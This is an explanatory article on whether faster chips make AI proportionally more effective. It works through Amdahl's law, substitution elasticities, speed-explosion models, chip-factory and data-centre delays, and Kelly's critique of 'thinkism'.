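# Whether faster hardware makes an AI proportionally more effective in the real world

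## What it means for an AI to think faster, and how bottlenecks limit the gain

An AI system running on faster chips produces the same output in less time, but it may not achieve proportionally more in the world. Forecasts of how quickly AI could change science, industry and AI research itself depend on whether it does. Some forecasters treat speed as close to a multiplier, so that a system thinking a thousand times faster would do roughly a thousand years' work in a year. Critics reply that most work also involves waiting for experiments, deliveries, buildings and other people, which faster chips don't speed up.

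A researcher's project might take ten weeks, with six spent thinking (reading, planning, calculating and writing up) and four spent waiting while a laboratory grows cells and measures them. If the researcher thinks ten times faster but the laboratory works at its old pace, the six weeks of thinking shrink to three working days and the four weeks of waiting stay the same. The project then takes 4.6 weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster.

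### Speed, copies and quality

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three kinds of improvement that people often conflate when they talk about AI getting faster. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding minds or organising them better makes it more capable. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at all. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares these to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

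An AI system's speed, in the strict sense, is its serial speed, meaning how quickly one system completes steps that must follow one another, like the lines of a calculation. Running more copies raises throughput, the total work that all the copies finish in a given time. A company that buys twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and double its throughput, but each copy will take just as long to finish its calculation.

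Grace reckoned that one person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Speed therefore looks more useful than numbers, since a fast mind can do the work of ten slow ones in turn, but its own work can't always be divided among them. Members of a group do have the advantage of knowing different things and trying different approaches, though copies of a single AI system may lack it. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggested that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

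Trammell's larger point is that doubling the number of researchers can produce the same paper twice, and a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Some work also has steps that must happen in order, however many people are available. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they must find, install and test each improvement before the next round can start. In AI research, many experiments are computations, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes something like faster chips.

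Forecasts tend to combine speed with intelligence and number of copies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The speed was the least speculative part, since systems of the time could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. According to Amodei, larger models had slowed systems down about as much as better chips had sped them up.

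*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by the AI forecasters Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, compares imaginary AI companies that own the same stock of chips. One is an ordinary company. Another has 50 times the serial speed, 50 times the workforce, and only world-class staff. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that the enhanced company would improve its AI methods about 20 times faster than the ordinary one. Although they expect fast AI progress, their estimate for all three improvements combined is well below the 50-fold increase in speed alone. A factor of three in that speed increase comes from AI systems working around the clock.

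### What the speed is for

The gain from speed also depends on the kind of result being measured. A mental task, such as a calculation or a chess move, takes little besides thinking, so the gain can be close to proportional. To develop a new capability, a system or its successor usually also needs training, data and trial runs. Changing something in the world, for example by getting a new drug to patients, requires materials, machinery and the agreement of other people as well.

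A gain on one task shrinks considerably when measured across the whole job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing at the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and applied standard economic models, and all of them estimated that a researcher's total output had more than doubled.

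Speed matters most to the argument for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable within months or less. (Bostrom counts only minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow.) In Bostrom's model, which Grace's *Superintelligence 6* summarises, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the improving. Once AI does most of it, the system's own speed increases the effort. A faster system produces a better successor sooner, and that successor works faster still, leaving governments and companies months to react when they might otherwise have had decades. This argument requires faster thinking to produce a nearly proportional gain in capability. In one version of the loop, the speed explosion, AI designs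 faster chips, runs on them and so designs the next ones sooner. That version also requires chip factories to keep up.

Grace applied the feedback loop to Google. If Google makes its search engine 10% quicker and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times faster. The feedback is real but almost too weak to notice, because searching is such a small part of the staff's work.

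### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind that example is Amdahl's law, the formula for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. The law is based on an argument that Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made against computers built from many processors. Amdahl observed that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions executed in production runs had gone to managing data, or "housekeeping", which seemed to require running in sequence. Extra processors would be idle during that work. The paper has no equations, but the formula takes only a few lines to derive.

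Let a whole project take one unit of time. A share *p* of that time is thinking, and the remaining 1 − *p* is everything else. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it now takes *p*/*s*, while everything else takes 1 − *p* as before. The speed-up *S* of the whole is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the researcher, *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, so *S* = 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which here is 2.5. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take four weeks. The first tenfold speed-up saves 5.4 weeks, but a second, which makes the researcher's thinking a hundred times faster than it was originally, saves only about half a week more.

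| Share of the project that is thinking | Whole project, thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Thinking instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

A tenfold increase in thinking speed makes a project close to ten times faster only when thinking takes up almost all of the project's time. The share of the project that is sped up can matter more than the size of the speed-up. For example, speeding up 90% of a project tenfold saves more time than speeding up 60% of it by any amount.

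Amdahl's figure of 40% for housekeeping limits the speedup to 2.5 times, the same ceiling as in the researcher's laboratory. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third, and he put the limit at five to seven times, which is about what the formula gives. He concluded that designers should build faster single processors. That was good advice for computers, because the slow part was computation and a faster processor would speed it up along with the rest. The advice does not carry over to the laboratory, because a faster chip for analysing cells does not make them divide sooner.

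The same formula covers copies of an AI, with the number of copies in place of *s* and the share of the work that can be divided among them in place of *p*. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to teams of AI agents and treats the part of a job that is new enough to need human thought as the slow share. Adding agents then speeds up the routine work but not the human's part.

The formula is exact for a fixed list of steps done one after another, where each takes a fixed share of the time and the slow ones can't be avoided. Real projects break these conditions, so the actual gain can be smaller or larger than the formula predicts. If the researcher was already thinking while the laboratory worked, and the two overlapped completely, the project took only six weeks to begin with. Thinking ten times faster then cuts it to four weeks, a gain of 1.5, which is less than the formula predicts.

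A more common objection is that the formula sets too low a limit, because a faster thinker would change the plan. Suppose the researcher could halve the laboratory work by doing twice as much thinking first, designing better experiments and learning more from old data. At normal speed, this would take twelve weeks of thinking and two of waiting, or fourteen weeks instead of the original ten. At ten times the thinking speed, the twelve weeks become 1.2 and the project takes 3.2 weeks, about 3.1 times as fast as the original. That exceeds 2.5, the supposed limit for infinite speed. The limit is correct for the original plan, but faster thinking makes it worthwhile to switch to a plan with more thinking and less waiting.

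Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop remains. But they argue that a fast thinker can sometimes find the answer in existing data, or replace one slow test with many quick, unreliable ones. This is clearly true some of the time, though how often varies by field and can't be determined from the formula.

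Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's, starts from the observation that people with more computing power take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. Similarly, a researcher who needs only three days of thinking per project can keep many projects going at once. If the laboratory can handle ten times the orders, throughput can rise tenfold, though each project still takes 4.6 weeks from start to finish. For a company screening thousands of unrelated compounds, this is nearly as good as finishing each project sooner, but it helps very little in research where each experiment depends on the last.

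Amdahl was less pessimistic than his law's reputation suggests. He conceded that it is hard to foresee how engineers will get past the next bottleneck, but noted that they had always managed it before.

### When thinking can partly replace experiments

When one input can replace another up to a point, economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily it can do so. This is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative cost changes by one percent and the user picks the cheapest mix. An elasticity of zero means the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input replaces the other.

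Let *C* be the amount of thinking, *E* the amount of experiment and *Y* the rate of progress, and give the two inputs equal weight:

Y = [0.5 C^ρ + 0.5 E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). With one unit of each input, the rate of progress is 1. If experiments stay at 1 while thinking grows without limit, a negative ρ makes C^ρ shrink towards zero, and progress approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −1 that ceiling is 2, and for ρ = −0.2 it is 0.5^(−5), or 32. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *E*, which has no ceiling, and positive values of ρ give no ceiling either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the ceilings in the last column below, for a case where computing power for experiments is the fixed input. The other columns follow from the same formula.

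| ρ | Elasticity | Progress with 10× thinking | With 1,000× thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

Even in the bottom row, where nothing caps progress, ten times the thinking yields 3.2 times the progress. So progress can grow less than proportionally with thinking even when it has no ceiling.

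The rows also start out almost identical. With twice the thinking, progress runs at 1.33 if ρ is −1 and at 1.41 if ρ is zero. The gap is only about 6%, even though further thinking can never more than double the pace of progress in the first case and can raise it without limit in the second. It is therefore hard to estimate ρ from modest changes, because the difference is small and the data are noisy. Forethought emphasises this problem. Economists often estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and people arguing about takeoff then extrapolate the result over many powers of ten. The estimates, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, also come from ordinary industries and compare more workers with fewer, not faster workers with slower ones.

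Other economists think the ceilings are low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy's tasks as "weak links", with an elasticity of substitution between them well below one. In this model, even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarcest task limits it. For example, a computer can invert a matrix at once, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

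So the dispute is at least as much about the height of the ceiling on the speedup as about whether one exists. With a ceiling of 2, ten years of progress would still take five years, but with a ceiling of 32 it could take less than four months, which most people would call a fast takeoff. Someone can therefore accept that experiments are a hard limit and still expect a very abrupt change.

The ceiling may also rise over time. Forethought cites Jones's 2003 suggestion that the elasticity is higher in the long run. A sudden influx of labour is short of equipment at first, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix of labour and equipment. Amodei similarly expects AI to be heavily constrained at first and to gradually find ways around the constraints. Forethought adds that fast AI could do this reorganising in days or weeks. That seems plausible where reorganising means rewriting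 software or redesigning experiments, but where it means building new equipment, the work would again be delayed.

### Kinds of bottleneck

Of the five recurring kinds of bottleneck, computing power is the only one that faster chips directly relieve. An AI company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas, and each training run contains long chains of computation in which no step can start until the one before it finishes.

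A shortage of data can limit progress however good the thinking is. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Construction is also a bottleneck for factories, laboratories and power stations. Physical processes are even harder to speed up. Cells and animals take time to grow, and when each experiment depends on the last, the waits add up.

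Projects also often need people's consent or attention. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman lists what sets the pace of research, including legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, hiring, visas, the years it takes to train a scientist, and the months it can take to find someone willing to review a paper. A government could shorten some of these delays, but a faster chip would not.

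Amodei also describes limits that don't come from waiting. In a chaotic system, where small errors multiply, a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly, so faster computation helps little. For science as a whole, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, forecasts that the physical parts of research and development will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, and that this gap will give people strong reasons to work directly on the physical bottlenecks.

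## AI that designs its own chips: the speed explosion argument and the time factories need

The speed explosion is the simplest argument for a fast takeoff because it requires AI to be only faster than human chip designers, not smarter. In theory, extra speed increases the AI's effectiveness far more than proportionally, but each new chip also has to be manufactured, which takes time.

### Two years, one year, six months

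The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, published an early version of the argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a much shorter one in 1996. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presents them together. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and human-level AI then takes over the design of new processors. If a doubling still costs two years of designers' work, the first one takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and the whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

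2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The first ten doublings make computers about a thousand times faster and finish about a day and a half before the four-year mark. Infinitely many more would have to fit into the remaining time.

The argument depends on which clock progress follows. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* points out that the historical record fits two rules equally well. Speed might double every so many calendar years, or every so many years of designers' working time. Human designers have always run at the same speed, so the two rules have never come apart. Under the second rule, if *y* is the work done so far in designer-years and *t* is calendar time, then

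dy/dt = 2^(y/2)

because the designers' speed doubles with every two years of work. The solution reaches infinity after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. That is sooner than four because the designers here benefit from each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling.

Solomonoff's own model is about numbers more than speed. His machine researchers don't think faster; there are just more and more of them. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that this rate is proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. Let *c* be the size of that community (1 at the start), *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on machine researchers:

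dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The constant *A* is (ln 2)/4, which gives the usual four-year halving in the cost of computing when *c* is 1. Spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then adds researchers faster. If a year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), Solomonoff's *c* becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long.

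This is growth in throughput, so it works only if research divides well among many researchers. Solomonoff thought it would, arguing in an afterthought to the paper that the parts of one large machine share ideas so freely that *n* times the capacity should give much more than *n* times the science. Trammell's worry about researchers producing the same paper twice is a reason to expect less than that.

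Solomonoff wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he did not take this one literally. He singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a radically new technology each time, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

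When Yudkowsky posted his version to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson immediately objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the sped-up designers experience them (Hanson 1996). The second objection is central because chips doubled in speed while designers, factories, suppliers and customers all worked at their ordinary pace, so the record doesn't show which of them set the rate of doubling. By 1998 Yudkowsky was calling the passage an illustration of positive feedback rather than a plausible scenario, and his 2008 essay reaches infinity only by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the designers.

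### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Chalmers separates the speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Chalmers doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence, so in principle either explosion could happen without the other, but they work well together. If a machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continues indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

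An intelligence explosion isn't necessarily fast, since each generation of AI might take ten years to design the next. Chalmers's claim that superintelligence would follow *soon* after human-level AI rests partly on the additional premise that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

Chalmers sorts the obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three classes. Structural obstacles keep the process from feeding on itself. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and the total never gets much past 20%. Correlation obstacles mean that one ability, say programming, explodes without improving the abilities people care about, such as science. Manifestation obstacles mean that the capacity to build better systems exists but goes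 unused, because the builders don't want to use it, other people stop them, or a disaster or a shortage of resources gets in the way. Chalmers considers this last class the most serious, and lack of will or deliberate prevention its most likely form.

Factory delays don't fit this scheme very well. The closest category is a shortage of resources, which Chalmers discusses mainly as a matter of energy and money. He expected the foreseeable supply of energy to last for many generations of machines. A factory delay makes every generation take longer, so an intelligence explosion would still be possible but much less sudden.

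In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers suggested that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could achieve as much in one second as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. The example is awkward because most of the project's money went to building and running plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Physicists thinking at that speed could have finished their calculations in the first second, but they would still have had to wait for people to build the plants before they could have a bomb.

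### A delay that does not shrink

Adding a factory to the series changes its character. Suppose that of the two years behind each doubling, 1.5 are design work and 0.5 is manufacture, and that only the design work speeds up. The *n*th doubling then takes

1.5 / 2^(n−1) + 0.5 years

| Doubling | Designers' speed while working on it | Years it takes, design only | Total years, design only | Years it takes, with manufacture | Total years, with manufacture |
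|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3rd | 4× | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 4.1 |
| 4th | 8× | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| 5th | 16× | 0.125 | 3.9 | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| 10th | 512× | 0.004 | 4.0 | 0.503 | 8.0 |

The design time for all future doublings adds up to three years, but each doubling also takes half a year of manufacture. The time per doubling therefore falls toward six months. Growth approaches four times its speed under human designers, the limit Amdahl's law gives when thinking takes 75% of the time. It remains exponential and does not become infinite at any date. If manufacture took one year of the original two-year doubling time, growth would become at most twice as fast.

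Even a fourfold increase in the rate of doubling makes a large difference. A computer that doubles in speed every two years gets about 41% faster each year, while one that doubles every six months becomes four times as fast each year. A thousandfold increase takes eight years instead of the twenty people would need. Both this series and the original would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, since both take years. But in the original, the last seven of the first ten doublings fit into six months, while with manufacturing time included they take almost four years.

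The conclusion depends on the assumption that the delay never shrinks. If every generation of designers cut manufacturing time by just 10%, the delays would add up to five years, and speed would again become infinite, after eight years instead of four. So whether the delay has a minimum matters more than how long it is today. Some minimum must exist, since chemical reactions and moving parts take time, but it could be far below what today's factories achieve.

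The series also assumes that every doubling needs its own trip through the factory. Designers running a thousand times faster than people would have 500 years to think during each six-month wait, enough time for about 333 doublings at 1.5 years of design work each. They couldn't plan that far ahead, because designers learn a good deal about what works by making chips and testing them. But it seems quite possible that they could skip manufacturing a generation or two, and then each trip through the factory would yield more than one doubling. As with the researcher's laboratory, there is no general answer to how far ahead a fast thinker can plan without testing anything.

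### From a design to a working chip

Design is the stage closest to pure thinking, and AI already does part of it. Google has used a machine-learning system called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its own AI chips. It says the system does this in hours, while people take weeks or months. But engineers also have many other design tasks, such as choosing the architecture, writing the logic and checking it.

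Giving human designers faster computers probably speeds up chip design much less than replacing the designers with programs. Yudkowsky guessed in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that if Intel's engineers had had computers from ten years in the future, a chip generation would have taken them perhaps 17 months instead of 18. A commenter objected that modern chips are so complex that engineers must simulate them before making them, which takes a great deal of computing. Yudkowsky replied that with old machines Intel would simply have bought more of them. Neither had figures from inside the company. On either view, a tool that engineers use some of the time can't speed them up as much as running the engineers on the chip would.

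Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, predicts that AI will take over hardware research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI developers have little data on it to train with. The tasks are also more varied than in software research, and checking whether an idea works often requires a physical experiment.

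Forethought estimates that, once the design is finished, it takes many months to bring a new technology into a chip factory and print a stock of chips with it. The wait depends on what has changed. A factory can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia straight away. An advance at ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, takes longer because ASML first has to build the improved machines and its customers have to install them. Even then, a factory makes each chip layer by layer in hundreds of sequential steps, so adding a second factory doubles the number of chips without delivering the first one any sooner.

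Building another factory takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started construction of its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. TSMC already knew how to make those chips, so it spent very little of that time inventing anything.

A speed explosion in the narrow sense might not need new factories. If existing factories can make the better chip, the AIs designing it need only enough of these chips to run on, and the chips can replace older ones in a building that already has power. But running many more copies, as in Solomonoff's model, takes more chips in total and more buildings with power.

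### Data centres, power and local consent

A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to the data firm Sightline Climate (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Sightline's February 2026 report warned that up to half of the world's projects due to open that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction, and at normal build times a project that had not broken ground by February was very unlikely to open before 2027.

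The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of the American data centre capacity due in 2026 is late or cancelled. It blames reports in which an AI tool collected press releases, treated unfounded announcements of gigawatt-sized projects as fact and misjudged construction schedules. SemiAnalysis agrees that some projects are being delayed or cancelled, but it correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would forecast 1.7 gigawatts of working capacity by the end of 2026. Some of the missing data centres would probably never have been built, so they are weak evidence about how long a serious project takes.

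Power equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives waiting times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. These figures call for some caution because they come from the blog of a company that sells data centre services. If they are roughly right, a developer who orders a transformer on the first day of construction could finish the building and then wait a year or more for power.

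A developer needs permission before any of this can happen. The proposed Sentinel Grove Technology Park in Florida, also known as Project Jarvis, would have used up to a gigawatt of electricity and brought as much as $13.5 billion of investment. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) describes how the developers promised a self-contained water supply and planned to set the buildings far enough back that drivers wouldn't see them. They still lost a key planning vote in October 2025, and they withdrew in February 2026 after the state's governor proposed regulating AI.

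This was the largest of at least 20 American projects that Heatmap's data service counted as cancelled after local opposition in the first quarter of 2026. Together they represented more than $41.7 billion of investment and at least 3.5 gigawatts of demand. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) gives Heatmap's earlier totals as two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in all of 2025.

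Relae counted 16 data center cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and put the halted investment at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) takes the count from the trade site Smart Cities Dive. Local governments formally refused seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The drop from Heatmap's 20 to Relae's 16 doesn't show that opposition was easing, because the two compile separate lists.

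Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) has much higher numbers because it includes delays as well as cancellations. It lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. Its second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both counts come from the same series, so the fall is real, though the first quarter was a record.

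These losses are small next to what developers have planned. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the American pipeline at 241 gigawatts, a third of it under active development, according to CIO Dive. The 3.5 gigawatts that Heatmap counted are about 1.5% of the whole pipeline, or a little over 4% of the active third. Local refusals had not by themselves stopped the boom, although some of the planned capacity will never be built for other reasons.

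In early 2026, legislators in 14 states also proposed moratoriums on data centres, and a ban in Maine failed by one vote in the state's House. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reported that by September governments from Alaska to Florida had begun to act before anyone proposed a specific project, and New York had started a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres.

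Faster AI could write a planning application in minutes, but the planning board would still meet on its usual dates, and at Sentinel Grove a more accommodating application didn't win the vote. In Chalmers's terms, this opposition is close to active prevention, though most opponents seem to be worried about water, land and electricity bills, not about a takeoff. The delay in the series could also grow, because more towns will have a reason to object as companies try to build more data centres.

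### Three feedback loops

Forethought's analysis replaces the single loop of the speed explosion with three. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design to improve each chip. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by doing all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials.

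| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model; less for improvements made after training | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

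Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The percentages also leave out human obstacles such as regulation, which is a large omission for data centres. The room for growth is measured in effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra computing power.

The slower feedback loops, in chip design and production, are more likely to keep accelerating than the software loop. Software may run into diminishing returns. Chip design looks less likely to, because each doubling of hardware research has historically gone with roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, although part of that gain came from inputs other than thinking. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and output more than doubles if they also improve the design. A takeoff through hardware could therefore be more likely than one through software and still give people much more warning,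 because it would be slower.

In one Forethought scenario, software and chip design together are too weak to sustain acceleration, so progress has to wait for robots to expand the factories. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up until capacity is doubling every few months or faster. In another scenario, a burst of software progress comes first and produces technology that shortens the factory delays, so the hardware loops are already fast when they start.

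That second scenario requires the minimum delay to be short. Forethought's evidence is that a population of fruit flies, and so its total number of brains, can double in days. This shows that physical processes can duplicate computing machinery in days rather than years, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly chip factories will be built. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, as Forethought notes, and nobody has a design for a factory that copies itself. Until someone does, the first few rounds of the production loop will take about as long as the factory in Arizona did.

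### Why the argument moved to software

Software improvements avoid most of these waits. A company that finds a better training method can use it on the chips it already owns, with no new factory or planning vote. Some improvements don't need a new model. Forethought expects the software loop to start first because it has fewer delays, the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff.

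The remaining delay is also easier to shorten. Training a model takes about three months, but that time is spent on computation, which a more efficient method can reduce. A chip factory's delay comes from construction, installation and chemistry, which better software affects only indirectly. In the series above, manufacturing still took half a year as the design time shrank towards zero. In the software loop, progress can shorten both the design work and the training, so the time per generation need not level off in the same way. However, developers may use the savings to train larger models, in which case training would still take about three months.

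Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software, more than hardware, was the biggest bottleneck to human-level AI. Newer economic models treat chips as an outside input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI capabilities speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. An acceleration that needed a new generation of chips for each step would not meet this definition, however fast the AI designed them.

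A software loop that runs on a fixed number of chips doesn't have to wait for factories, but its growing population of AI researchers has to share the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically depended on increasing amounts of computing power, and that limits on electricity and capital may slow its growth. If that dependence continues, slow factories and data centres will still hold back the software loop, because its researchers will have too few chips for experiments.

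## A very fast mind in a slow world: the dispute over experiments

A mind that worked exactly like a human researcher's, but a thousand times faster, would have about 2.7 years to think in every calendar day. If it ordered a custom protein from a laboratory that delivers in 72 hours, the wait would feel like eight years. AI researchers queuing for scarce chips would have a milder version of this problem. Writers on AI have argued about such a mind since at least 2008. Some think the waiting cancels most of the advantage of speed, while others think that a mind with eight years to prepare for each delivery would need very few deliveries.

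A short formula separates the two positions. Suppose a discovery takes *N* rounds of experiment, and each round depends on the result of the one before. A round needs *h* hours of thinking at human speed and *w* hours of waiting. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the discovery takes

T = N × (h/s + w)

As *s* grows, thinking time approaches zero and *T* approaches *N* × *w*. With *N* fixed, this is Amdahl's law again. But extra speed could also reduce *N*, as it did when the researcher thought for longer and needed only half the laboratory work. The table gives the total time when thinking is instant.

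| Wait per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (a fast protein order) | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 83 years |
| 2 years (most of a laboratory mouse's life) | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

People who expect a fast takeoff usually have the top left of this table in mind, and their critics the bottom right.

### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

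Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published the best-known version of the criticism in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He was answering a scenario popular among believers in the Singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world too quickly for anyone to foresee the result. In that scenario, a new superhuman AI takes over the Internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it can design artificial proteins, and it orders them by email from a dozen laboratories. The proteins arrive in two days and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices.

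Kelly predicted that not much would happen on the day after such an AI appeared. He thought the scenario confused intelligence with work, and he called the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". His main example is ageing. Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing scientific literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argued that an AI could not produce working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

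A simulated cell can run as fast as the computer allows, but Kelly argued that someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, whose processes don't speed up.

These examples are strong evidence against the instant discovery described in the scenario, but much weaker evidence for Kelly's other claim, that his readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. He accepted that AI would speed up science, and hoped the speedup would be significant, but never estimated its size. He guessed that thinking may be only a small part of science. If it takes up 20% of the time, Amdahl's law leaves little to gain and Kelly is right, but if it takes up 90%, a century of progress could fit into a decade.

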